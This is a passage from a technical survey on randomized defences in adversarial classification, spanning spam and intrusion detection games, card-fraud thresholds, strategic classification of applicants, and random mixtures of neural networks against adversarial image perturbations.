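In the main numerical example of Dritsoula and colleagues, a user can hit a server up to 100 times. An attacker gains 1 per hit and loses 120 if detected, while the defender loses 140 for a false alarm. One user in five is an attacker, and the number of hits by an ordinary user follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 20.

Their formulas imply that attackers make at least 23 hits. The probability of detection rises by $1/120$ with each further hit and reaches 64% at 100. The defender catches only about 2% of attackers and flags about 0.5% of ordinary users. Even so, the attacker's payoff falls from 100 without detection to 23. The best fixed threshold, which flags anyone with 32 or more hits, would raise the defender's loss from 25.5 to 32.7.

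The defender lets some users who make 100 hits go unflagged, even though ordinary users almost never make that many. Dritsoula and colleagues found this counter-intuitive. Flagging 100 hits every time would not lower the most attackers can earn, because they already earn no more from 100 hits than from 23.

Dritsoula and colleagues then varied the payoffs. As the value of each hit rose relative to the penalty for being detected, attackers made more hits, and in the extreme case they always made the maximum number even though the defender always caught them. As the penalty for false alarms rose, the attacker's payoff increased in steps, as in the table above. Small errors in estimating that penalty may therefore make no difference to how attackers behave.

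Another example considers whether the defender should pay for a second feature. At first, the defender counts only visits to a valuable server. The new feature measures how many of a user's connections fail, which tends to be high for attackers scanning a network for weak points. The defender benefits greatly while attackers don't know about the feature, but loses much of that benefit once they do. After both sides adjust, the defender is still better off than with one feature, but the gain is much smaller than it was initially.

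### Several kinds of attacker

The derivation above relies on a single type of attacker and a detection cost that is the same for every message. Roussillon and Loiseau removed both restrictions in 2021. In their game, an attacker of type $i$ gains $g_i(v)$ from an undetected message $v$ and loses $l_i(v)$ from a detected one. Both amounts can vary freely between messages, so blocked spam can earn nothing. This is a Bayesian game, in which the defender knows the possible types and how common each is, but not which type it is facing.

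Suppose the defender wants to hold each type $i$ to a payoff of at most $G_i$. It has to flag each message often enough that no type can earn more, which requires a probability of

$$\pi_G(v)=\max\left\{0,\ \max_i\frac{g_i(v)-G_i}{g_i(v)+l_i(v)}\right\}$$

For example, a message might be worth 10 to a fraudster and 2 to an advertiser, with no loss to either if the defender flags it. The defender must flag the message 60% of the time to hold the fraudster's expected gain to 4, and 25% of the time to hold the advertiser's to 1.5, so it uses the larger rate.

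To find the equilibrium, the defender only has to choose one number $G_i$ for each type. With $q_i$ as the share of attackers of type $i$ and $C(v)$ as the cost of a false alarm on message $v$, it maximizes

$$-p\sum_i q_iG_i-(1-p)\sum_v C(v)\,P_N(v)\,\pi_G(v)$$

It can then draw a number $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each message and flag the message if $\pi_G(v)\ge t$. This is the random threshold mentioned earlier, with the probability of detection as the score.

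Attackers no longer copy ordinary behaviour exactly. For each message that the defender sometimes flags, the total use by all attacker types, weighted by how much detection changes their payoffs, must match the expected loss from false alarms on that message. With a single type, the more attackers stand to lose from detection, the less they use a message relative to ordinary users.

In a test with two types of attacker, one preferred high-numbered messages and the other low-numbered ones. When both were equally common, the first type could send more rewarding messages than when it was the only attacker, because the defender had less reason to guard against it. When the second type made up only 5% of attackers, the first was almost as constrained as when it was alone, and the second benefited from being rare.

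### Learning the strategy from a sample

The last sum runs over every possible message and requires knowing how often ordinary users send each one. Roussillon and Loiseau replace it with an average over a labelled sample, so the linear program grows with the sample rather than with the number of possible messages. They prove that the probability of missing the exact optimum shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, though the rate can be very slow. The sample must record each attacker's type, and the defender still needs to know the payoffs.

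They illustrated the method with 284,807 card payments by European customers in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They used only the amount of each payment and replaced the recorded frauds with a fraudster who responds to the bank's strategy. The fraudster gains the payment's amount $A$ if undetected and nothing otherwise. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank a fraction $f$ of its amount. The bank then flags a payment larger than $G$ with probability $1-G/A$.

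Since a false alarm on that payment costs $f(A-G)$ on average, we can work out the best $G$ directly. It is the amount at which the share of genuine payments larger than $G$ equals

$$\frac{p}{(1-p)f}$$

This share is about 29% when $f=0.006$ and about 2% when $f=0.074$. At the lower value of $f$, the trained strategy flagged €700 payments about 90% of the time, so a fraudster could expect to gain only about €70 per attempt. At the higher value, it flagged them about 10% of the time, and the expected gain was about €630.

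Customers would soon complain if a bank questioned nine out of ten genuine €700 payments. Roussillon and Loiseau say that the payoffs are only illustrative. The data also contain 28 anonymized features that this version doesn't use. In the model, such features help only if imitating ordinary values reduces fraudsters' payoffs, or if ordinary customers rarely have the values that fraudsters need.

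In the appendix to the longer version of their paper, Roussillon and Loiseau test how close the trained strategy comes to the optimum. In an artificial bank-fraud game with 25,692 possible amounts, samples of 5,000 gave almost the optimal payoff on average, although training usually missed the exact optimum. In a game with four types of attacker and 19 yes-or-no features, which allow 524,288 messages, a sample of 100 was enough for a nearly perfect score.

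That second result is less impressive than it looks. All the payoffs in the game were random numbers between 10 and 20, and only 10% of senders were attackers, so by a rough calculation a defender who never flagged anything would already score about 98%. The bank-fraud game is better evidence that small samples are enough.

The defender can also learn without a stored sample, by adjusting the numbers $G_i$ after each message. An attack by type $i$ lowers $G_i$, and an ordinary message that the defender might have flagged raises one of them. Roussillon and Loiseau measure regret, the extra loss compared with the best strategy in hindsight, and prove that it grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of messages, so the average extra loss shrinks towards zero. Adjusting a separate probability for every possible message has a similar guarantee, but with 20 yes-or-no features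 and losses of about 1 per message, that guarantee is uninformative until the defender has seen roughly 270 billion messages.

### When some of the people changing their features deserve to pass

In the strategic classification research on loan and university applicants mentioned earlier, rejecting a qualified applicant counts as an error, and the money qualified applicants spend on looking better counts as waste.

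Braverman and Garg's *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* gives an example in which half of the applicants have a score of 1 and are unqualified, and half have a score of 2 and are qualified. Being accepted is worth 1, and raising a score from 1 to 2 costs 0.5. If the decision-maker accepts only applicants with a score of 2, the unqualified applicants all raise their scores, and half of the decisions are right. No other fixed rule does better. If the decision-maker instead accepts everyone with a score of 2 and half of those with a score of 1, raising the score gains an applicant 0.5 and costs 0.5, so nobody does it, and 75% of decisions are right.

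Braverman and Garg define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost to qualified applicants of changing their features. They prove that, for a single feature and under mild conditions on costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to change. The proof starts with any rule and calculates each applicant's highest possible payoff, which is the probability of acceptance minus the cost of reaching it. A new rule accepts each applicant with a probability equal to that payoff, without requiring any change. Under the new rule, moving from one score to another never raises the probability of acceptance by more than the cost of the move.

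Getting the decision-maker to stick to the rule is difficult. Once everyone reports their true score, the decision-maker can get every decision right by rejecting all applicants with a score of 1, but applicants who expect this will start changing their scores again. Braverman and Garg proved that any random rule that is more accurate than the best fixed one has this problem. Lisý and colleagues' defender needed to commit to its strategy for the same reason. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, by contrast, attackers keep attacking just often enough that the defender has no reason to abandon its mixture.

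A lender may also be legally required to treat identical applicants identically. The 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* calls this a policy dilemma, since the law may not allow the most accurate rule. Braverman and Garg suggest making the features themselves noisier, for instance by restricting the information the decision-maker receives. The rule itself can then stay fixed, and in some of their examples the noise improves both accuracy and fairness between groups with different costs. Geary and Gouk think the regulations may need to be reconsidered. They also proved that learning a randomized rule from data takes about as many examples as learning a fixed one, though they ran no experiments.

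### Revealing the draw

In all of these games, the random draw is useful because the attacker or applicant can't see it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies a setting in which the decision-maker does better by revealing the draw. Applicants arrive one at a time, each chosen before the draw by an adversary who knows the probabilities. The decision-maker then announces the rule it has drawn, and the applicant responds. The paper cites a 2023 result by Ahmadi and colleagues that hiding the draw can make regret grow in proportion to the number of applicants, while revealing it keeps the growth slower.

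Keeping the random choice secret can hurt qualified applicants. Suppose a lender requires one of two certificates, chosen at random, and each qualified applicant can get only one. If the lender announces its choice, these applicants get the right certificate; otherwise, it turns half of them away. A spam filter has no such reason to reveal its draw, because no spammer deserves to get through. In the lending example, the randomness protects against whoever chooses the applicants rather than the applicants themselves.

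One of Hutton and colleagues' algorithms occasionally announces that it will accept everyone, so that applicants have no reason to alter their reports and it can learn what they would have reported honestly. With 100 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants, it would do this for about 2% of the applicants. The algorithm is for cases in which one of the candidate rules makes no mistakes.

Randomizing helps in such cases only for a limited time. Hutton and colleagues proved that for long enough sequences, no randomized method can improve on the lower limit already known for fixed methods, which is proportional to the complexity of the candidate rules and to the number of ways an applicant can change. For shorter sequences, their randomized method has a better guarantee than any known fixed one. When no candidate rule is perfect, they reduced the best known regret from roughly $T^{3/4}$ to $T^{1/2}$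 for $T$ applicants. For a million applicants, that is a drop from about 32,000 mistakes to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. This improvement requires that the decision-maker be free to use rules outside the original list.

### Does each side know the other's payoffs?

An equilibrium calculation usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's payoffs and knows that the other knows its own. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, call this unrealistic in security, where opponents hide such information. They propose that the defender treat the attacker's payoffs and beliefs as random quantities. It simulates many possible attackers, finds the best attack for each, and uses the results to estimate the probability that an original message $x$ will arrive as $x'$. The estimated chance of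 receiving $x'$ from a spammer is then

$$P(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_x P(x\to x')\,P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

This extends Dalvi and colleagues' formula, in which the defender knew the spammer's payoffs and every $P(x\to x')$ was 0 or 1.

The defender then makes whichever decision has the highest expected payoff. The defender has no reason to randomize, because once it has fixed beliefs about what attackers will send, no mixture can do better than its best component. In the first two-filter game, a defender who thinks that spammers are equally likely to disguise messages against A and B would always run A and expect to miss 50% of disguised spam, compared with 56% for the equilibrium mixture. But if spammers notice and disguise everything against A, the defender misses 90%.

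Naveiro and colleagues recognize that the attacker reasons about the defender, the defender reasons about the attacker's reasoning, and so on. They stop at the level where the defender has no more information. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) cites studies in which people rarely reason beyond the second level. Stopping there is reasonable for a person playing once, but less reassuring for spammers who can learn what the filter does by sending thousands of test messages, without reasoning about it.

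A Bayesian game like Roussillon and Loiseau's answers part of the objection, because the defender no longer needs to know which type of attacker it faces. Banks and colleagues reply that such games still assume both sides share the same beliefs about how common each type is. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) adds that methods for dropping this assumption exist but are not widely used. Banks and colleagues list several other complaints about game theory, including that its solutions are pessimistic and expensive, but concede that none is decisive.

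The shared-belief assumption matters less in these games than in most, because the defender's strategy limits its own loss whatever the attacker knows or wants. The defender needs to know how much it loses from attacks, but not how much the attacker gains. Take the three-message example with a false-alarm cost of 2, and suppose the attacker loses only 2.5 when detected, although the defender assumed 5. The attacker will send only messages worth 3. If each detection still saves the defender 5, the average loss from attacks remains $3-0.4\times5=1$. It doubles to 2 only if the defender was also wrong about its own savings and each detection saves it just 2.5. The defender lacks this protection in games where the two sides' stakes are unrelated, such as Lisý and colleagues'.

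*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) studies a firm that judges two successive groups of applicants and is uncertain how much it will cost the second group to change their features.

The complaint about pessimism is harder to answer. In the three-message example, suppose some attackers always send the message worth 3, whatever the defender does. Against them, a fixed rule that flags only that message gives the defender a payoff of 1.2, while the equilibrium mixture gives −1.8. Against attackers who adapt, the fixed rule gives −2.8 and the mixture still gives −1.8. The fixed rule is therefore better than the mixture when more than a quarter of attackers don't adapt.

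But the defender can use what it believes about attackers and still randomize. It could always flag messages worth 3 and flag those worth 2 one time in five. This gives 0.72 against attackers who don't adapt and −2.28 against those who do. It is better than both the equilibrium mixture and the fixed rule if between 16% and 52% of attackers don't adapt.

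## Mixing neural networks against small input changes

Neural networks can misclassify images after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples. From 2020 on, several groups studied whether choosing one of several networks at random would help prevent these errors.

In most of this work the attacker pays nothing for an alteration but may change an input $x$ only into some $x'$ within a distance $\varepsilon$. A common limit for small photographs is 8/255 on each colour value, about 3% of its range. The attacker may alter inputs of every class, whereas a spammer alters only spam. The usual measure is the adversarial risk, the share of inputs that the defender gets wrong when the attacker makes the worst allowed change to each one. If the defender draws a classifier $h$ from a distribution $\mu$, this is

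$$R_\varepsilon(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\,:\,d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\Pr_{h\sim\mu}\big(h(x')\ne y\big)\Big]$$

where $y$ is the true class. The maximum comes before the probability because the attacker knows the distribution but has to choose $x'$ before the draw.

### A small penalty for attacking

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) studies a two-class game that penalizes the attacker for altering inputs. The attacker's payoff is the share of inputs misclassified minus $\lambda$ times the share altered, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. In a second version, the penalty depends on the average distance the inputs are moved. The game is zero-sum, so the attacker's penalty is added to the defender's payoff.

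They proved that this game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, provided that both classes can occur anywhere in the input space. The attacker alters only inputs close enough to the decision boundary to cross it, because any other change incurs the penalty $\lambda$ without changing the predicted class. The defender's best response is to reverse the labels in the strips beside the boundary. The old attack then fails, so the attacker has to change it. Without the penalty, such an equilibrium can exist. In their example of two overlapping bell curves, the attacker pushes every input towards the other class, and the defender has no better place for the boundary.

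Pinot and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed classifier $h_1$, some mixture does better in this game. To build the mixture, the defender finds the best attack on $h_1$ and adds a second classifier $h_2$, the best response to that attack. The defender must use $h_1$ with a probability greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$.

Suppose $\lambda=0.3$ and the defender uses $h_1$ 80% of the time. An attack that fools only $h_1$ has a net gain of $0.8-0.3=0.5$, down from 0.7 when the defender always uses $h_1$. An attack that fools only $h_2$ has a net gain of $0.2-0.3=-0.1$, so it isn't worth making. Adding $h_2$ reduces the gain from attacks on $h_1$ without making attacks on $h_2$ worthwhile. The hidden random choice between a lenient and a strict spam filter deterred the spammer in the same way.

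### When both sides randomize

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists if both players may randomize. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, proved that at least an approximate equilibrium exists in the game without a penalty. The attacker has an exactly optimal strategy, and the defender can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk by randomizing over classifiers. If the defender has a finite number of classifiers, the equilibrium is exact.

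The theorem requires a loss that is bounded, never negative and upper semi-continuous in the input, which means that the loss can't jump up as the input moves away from a point. A loss that counts errors meets these conditions for neural networks with continuous activation functions, as long as an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a closely related game.

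A mixed equilibrium can put all its probability on one classifier, so the theorem doesn't show that mixing helps. Meunier and colleagues give an example in which mixing seems to help. Half of the inputs are at 0 on a line and belong to class 0. A quarter are at $-1$ and a quarter are at $1$, all in class 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One of the two classifiers assigns class 1 to everything below $-1/2$, and the other assigns class 1 to everything above $1/2$.

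Each classifier misclassifies a quarter of the inputs without an attack and all of them under attack. If the defender chooses between the classifiers with equal probability, the attacker has to guess which way to move the inputs at 0, and is right half the time. The attacker can still make the other inputs look like 0. The adversarial risk therefore falls from 100% to 75%.

### A test that overstated the gain

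Pinot and colleagues tried their method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained the first network by adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. They trained the second network in the ordinary way on images altered to fool the first. The defender used the first network 80% of the time.

| Classifier | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack |
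|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained network | 83% | 42% |
| Mixture of two | 80% | 55% |

The mixture appeared to gain 13 points under attack at a cost of 3 points on unaltered images. But the 55% is too high to be right. An attacker can ignore the second network and attack only the first. If the first network then gets 42% right, the mixture can't do better than

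$$0.8\times42\%+0.2\times100\%=53.6\%$$

even if the second network never makes a mistake. In fact the second network is easy to fool, so the true figure must be much lower.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found that the test was flawed because it looked for changes that raise the average loss of the two networks. They proved that, for linear classifiers, this amounts to attacking a blend of the classifiers, which the defender may never use. Such an attack can fail to fool either classifier even when other allowed changes would succeed. They designed a test that considers the classifiers individually and repeated the measurements.

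| Images and type of network | Adversarially trained network alone | Mixture, earlier test | Mixture, better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

In all 16 combinations of images, network and type of limit they compared, the mixture was less accurate under attack than the first network alone, by 1.5 to 8.2 points. In these mixtures, the defender used the first network about 90% of the time. Since 90% of 45.7% is 41.1%, the 40.7% in the first row is about what a defender would get if the second network contributed nothing. *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) independently reports that better attacks defeat this defence.

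Training networks to be different didn't solve the problem. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each classified about 87% of images correctly when the changes targeted one of the others. An even mixture of the three scored 43.4% on the earlier test but only 14.9% on the better test. If no single change could fool two of the networks at once, the mixture would have been right about two-thirds of the time on images that all three normally classify correctly. A change designed for one network usually doesn't affect the others, but an attacker can often find one that fools several at once if they look for it.

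Meunier and colleagues reported a smaller gain on CIFAR-10, a little over one point under attack, with no loss on unaltered images. They kept the better of two training runs, and they too adapted a standard attack to mixtures, so the gain might disappear under a stronger attack. Researchers are still developing such attacks, for example in *Lattice Climber Attack* (Heredia, Négrevergne and Chevaleyre, 2025).

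### Limits on the gain, and a better mixture

The lower limit that Dbouk and Shanbhag gave for five classifiers in their 2023 paper is one case of a general bound. Let $\eta_1\le\eta_2\le\dots\le\eta_M$ be the error rates of $M$ classifiers under attack. Whatever probabilities the defender chooses, the mixture's error rate is at least

$$\min\left\{\eta_1,\ \frac{\eta_2}{2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\eta_M}{M}\right\}$$

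and at most $\eta_M$. The bounds hold for any classifiers and any closed and bounded set of allowed changes.

The ResNet-20 mixture combined a network with an error rate of 54.3% and one that an attacker could always fool. Any mixture of these two has an error rate of at least 50%, so none could have reached the 61.1% accuracy of the earlier test. Adding a second classifier helps only if its error rate is less than twice that of the first.

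The upper bound means a mixture is never worse than its worst member. Averaging the networks' scores can be worse than using the worst network, because a change that fools none of the networks can still fool their average.

Dbouk and Shanbhag then trained networks specifically for mixing. They trained each new network on images altered to fool the whole mixture, including the new network, and recalculated the probabilities as they went. With four or five networks, the mixture was 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points more accurate under attack than a single adversarially trained network. It was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images in all six comparisons.

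A single network is a weak comparison, however, because the defender has already trained four or five. Most of the gain came from simply having several networks. In one comparison, a single network scored 42.0% under attack, drawing at random from five independently trained networks scored 45.8%, and drawing from five trained for mixing scored 47.4%. The defender could also run all the networks and combine their scores with a fixed rule. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

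| Classifier | Unaltered images | Under attack | Networks run per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 81.0% | 48.7% | 1 |
| Random draw from four | 83.5% | 52.1% | 1 |
| Combined scores of four | 85.1% | 52.2% | 4 |

On all three types of network, the two methods with four networks were within about 0.1 points of each other under attack. The fixed rule was 0.6 to 1.5 points better on unaltered images. The training methods differed, so these differences don't isolate the effect of randomizing. But they suggest the main benefit of the random draw here is that it needs a quarter of the computation.

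The results were also far from the theoretical limit. The best mixture of five ResNet-20 networks misclassified 52.7% of attacked images, while the lower bound for five networks that each misclassify 58% is 11.6%.

### When the attacker has to guess

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) gives an exact condition for a mixture to outperform its own members. The condition uses the matching penny gap, named after the game in which one player tries to guess which side of a coin the other has chosen. For a given input, the gap is the probability of drawing a classifier that the attacker could fool with some change, minus the probability that the attacker's best single change fools the drawn classifier. If the defender draws one of three classifiers with equal probability, and the attacker could fool any of them but at most two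 with the same change, the gap is $1-2/3=1/3$.

The mixture's adversarial risk equals the average risk of its members minus the average gap. It beats the best member exactly when

$$\text{average gap}>\text{average risk of the members}-\text{risk of the best member}$$

This extends Dbouk and Shanbhag's rule for two classifiers to any number. It also covers defences that add random noise to a network's weights or inputs, which is equivalent to drawing from infinitely many classifiers.

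The gap in risk between using a single classifier and drawing one at random can be as large as 1. An example is an input at the centre of a circle whose radius is the attacker's limit, with linear classifiers whose boundaries each touch the circle at a different point. Moving the input to one of these points fools only the classifier whose boundary touches there. Each classifier used alone therefore has a risk of 1, while a random draw from all of them has a risk of 0.

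At the other extreme, the gap is zero whenever the regions that the classifiers assign to a class are nested, one inside the next. Different thresholds on the same score give nested regions, because an attack that evades a strict threshold also evades a lenient one. Random thresholds therefore can't help in this game. They helped in intrusion detection because attackers gained more from stronger attacks in that game.

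### With two classes, a fixed rule can do as well

In the circle example, the defender could avoid the problem by assigning the correct class to everything in the circle, but no linear classifier of the required kind does that. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that, with two classes, every mixture has a fixed rule that performs at least as well under attack. The rule assigns class 1 to an input $x$ whenever $h(x)>t$, where $h(x)$ is the probability that the mixture assigns $x$ to class 1 and $t$ is a suitable threshold.

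To see why, suppose the defender implements the mixture by drawing $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then applying this rule. Each input still gets class 1 with probability $h(x)$. The attacker's best option for a class 0 input is to move it to the reachable point where $h$ is highest. This move succeeds for every $t$ at which any move would, so knowing $t$ would not help the attacker. The same holds for class 1 inputs, with the attacker choosing the reachable point where $h$ is lowest. The mixture is therefore no better under attack than the average of the fixed threshold rules, and at least one of those rules is as good as their average.

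In Meunier and colleagues' example, the mixture assigns class 1 with probability $1/2$ on both outer parts of the line and never in the middle. This gives only two different threshold rules.

| Rule | Wrong without attack | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Either original classifier | 25% | 100% |
| Even mixture of the two | 25% | 75% |
| Class 1 on both outer parts ($t<1/2$) | 0% | 100% |
| Always class 0 ($t\ge1/2$) | 50% | 50% |

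Under attack, the mixture makes fewer errors than either of its members but more than a rule that always chooses class 0. That rule makes more errors than the mixture on unaltered inputs, so the defender has to consider how common attacks are. If attackers alter fewer than half of the inputs, assigning class 1 to both outer parts makes fewer errors than the mixture. If they alter more than half, always choosing class 0 makes fewer errors than the mixture. At exactly half, all three do equally well.

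For a mixture of networks, the fixed rule is a weighted vote, and the share of votes needed to assign class 1 may be more or less than half. The defender has to run every network on every input. For a defence that adds random noise to the input, the fixed rule classifies many noisy copies and compares the share in class 1 with a threshold. This closely resembles randomized smoothing, which can also certify how far an attacker would have to move an input to change its classification. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) extends such certificates to inputs that combine continuous data, such as images, with discrete data, such as text.

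In practice the share is estimated from a random sample, so the classification of the same input could still vary. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proposes drawing the random numbers once and reusing them for every majority vote. The number of draws needed grows only logarithmically with the number of changes available to the attacker.

The theorem also implies that, for some vote threshold, a vote among the 100 SpamAssassin weightings would do at least as well as the random draw against a spammer who could make any allowed change without penalty. It doesn't cover attackers who incur a penalty for each change, as the simulated spammer did.

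The same difference explains why this theorem doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' result. An attack that carries a penalty of 0.3 and succeeds 20% of the time isn't worth making, but if the defender revealed $t$, the attacker could make it only when it would succeed.

The fixed rule may also be outside the defender's family of classifiers. In one of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' examples, the best linear classifier has an adversarial risk of $1/3$, while an even mixture of two linear classifiers has a risk of $1/4$. A vote between two linear classifiers can produce a wedge-shaped region, which no single linear classifier can produce. Mixing a finite number of classifiers brings no gain if the family includes a rule for every union and intersection of its members' class-1 regions.

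### Three classes and three look-alikes

With three classes, a randomized classifier can beat every fixed one, even when the attacker faces no penalty for altering inputs. Suppose the inputs are images of a cat, a dog and a fox, all equally common. The attacker can alter any two of them into the same image, but not all three.

A fixed classifier assigns one label to each of these shared look-alikes. If it labels both of the cat's look-alikes "cat", the cat is safe, but the attacker can make the dog or the fox be classified as a cat. Protecting the dog as well would require labeling the image shared by the cat and the dog "dog", which would expose the cat. Every pair of animals has this conflict, so a fixed classifier can protect at most one of the three.

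The defender can instead toss a fair coin at each look-alike to choose between the two animals it could be. Every animal then has a $1/2$ chance of getting the right label, and the adversarial risk falls from $2/3$ to $1/2$. No other probabilities do better. Let $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ be the three animals' chances of getting the right label under attack. Any two of these add up to at most 1, because each pair of animals shares a look-alike. Adding the three inequalities gives $p_1+p_2+p_3\le 3/2$, an average of at most $1/2$. The coin doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs, since the defender tosses it only for look-alikes.

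The gain from mixing depends closely on how far the attacker can move an input. If the three inputs are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of one unit, the attacker can move any two of them to the same point once the limit reaches half a unit, and all three once it reaches $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.577.

| Attacker's limit | Protected by the best fixed rule | Protected by the best random rule |
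|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 to just below 0.577 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.577 or more | 33% | 33% |

If two of the animals belonged to the same class, a fixed rule could protect both by always assigning the look-alikes to that class. That would protect two-thirds of the inputs, and no random rule could do better.

In this example, randomizing helps only if each animal makes up less than half of the inputs. If the cat made up 60%, protecting only the cat would work better than tossing a coin. The gain also disappears if the attacker can try twice, because a fresh coin toss for each try protects each animal both times only a quarter of the time.

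### Which data sets leave room for a gain

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, generalized this example to any finite set of inputs. Two inputs conflict if they belong to different classes and the attacker can alter them into the same image. A fixed rule protects a set of inputs in which no two conflict. A random rule gives each input a probability of being safe. If the attacker can alter a group of inputs, each from a different class, into the same image, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. As in the inspection problem, finding the best fixed rule requires whole-number variables, while finding the best random rule takes only a linear program.

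Randomizing can also help when inputs conflict in a ring. If each of five inputs conflicts only with its two neighbours, a fixed rule can protect only two of them, or 40%, while coin tosses protect each input half the time. In a ring of four, a fixed rule can already protect half by choosing two opposite inputs. When there are only two classes, the inputs in a ring must alternate between them, so the ring always has an even number of members. This is part of the reason randomizing brings no gain with two classes.

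Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that randomizing can help only if the set of inputs contains at least one of these structures:

- a group in which every pair conflicts but no look-alike is common to the whole group, such as the three animals;
- a ring with an odd number of inputs, at least five, and no other conflicts among them;
- the reverse of such a ring, in which two inputs conflict exactly when they would not conflict in the ring.

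If a set contains one of these structures, randomizing helps for some frequencies of the inputs but not necessarily for the actual ones.

When the limit applies separately to each colour value, as in most of the CIFAR tests, the first structure can't occur, because if every pair in a group of inputs conflicts, the whole group shares a look-alike. The gain would have to come from odd rings or their reverses.

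In theory, randomizing can protect many more inputs than a fixed rule. With 100 inputs of 100 different classes, in which every pair shares a look-alike but no three do, a fixed rule protects 1% of the inputs and coin tosses protect 50%. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues constructed other data sets with a gain close to 50 percentage points, including some where the limit on changes applies to each input value separately. They did not measure how often such patterns occur in real collections of images. If no two inputs of different classes share a look-alike, a fixed rule could in principle protect them all, so randomizing could not improve on it.

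Their method applies only to finite data. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) considers every classifier that assigns probabilities to the classes, not only neural networks. The lowest possible risk over all these classifiers is therefore a lower bound on the risk of any neural network, so it can serve as a benchmark for training.
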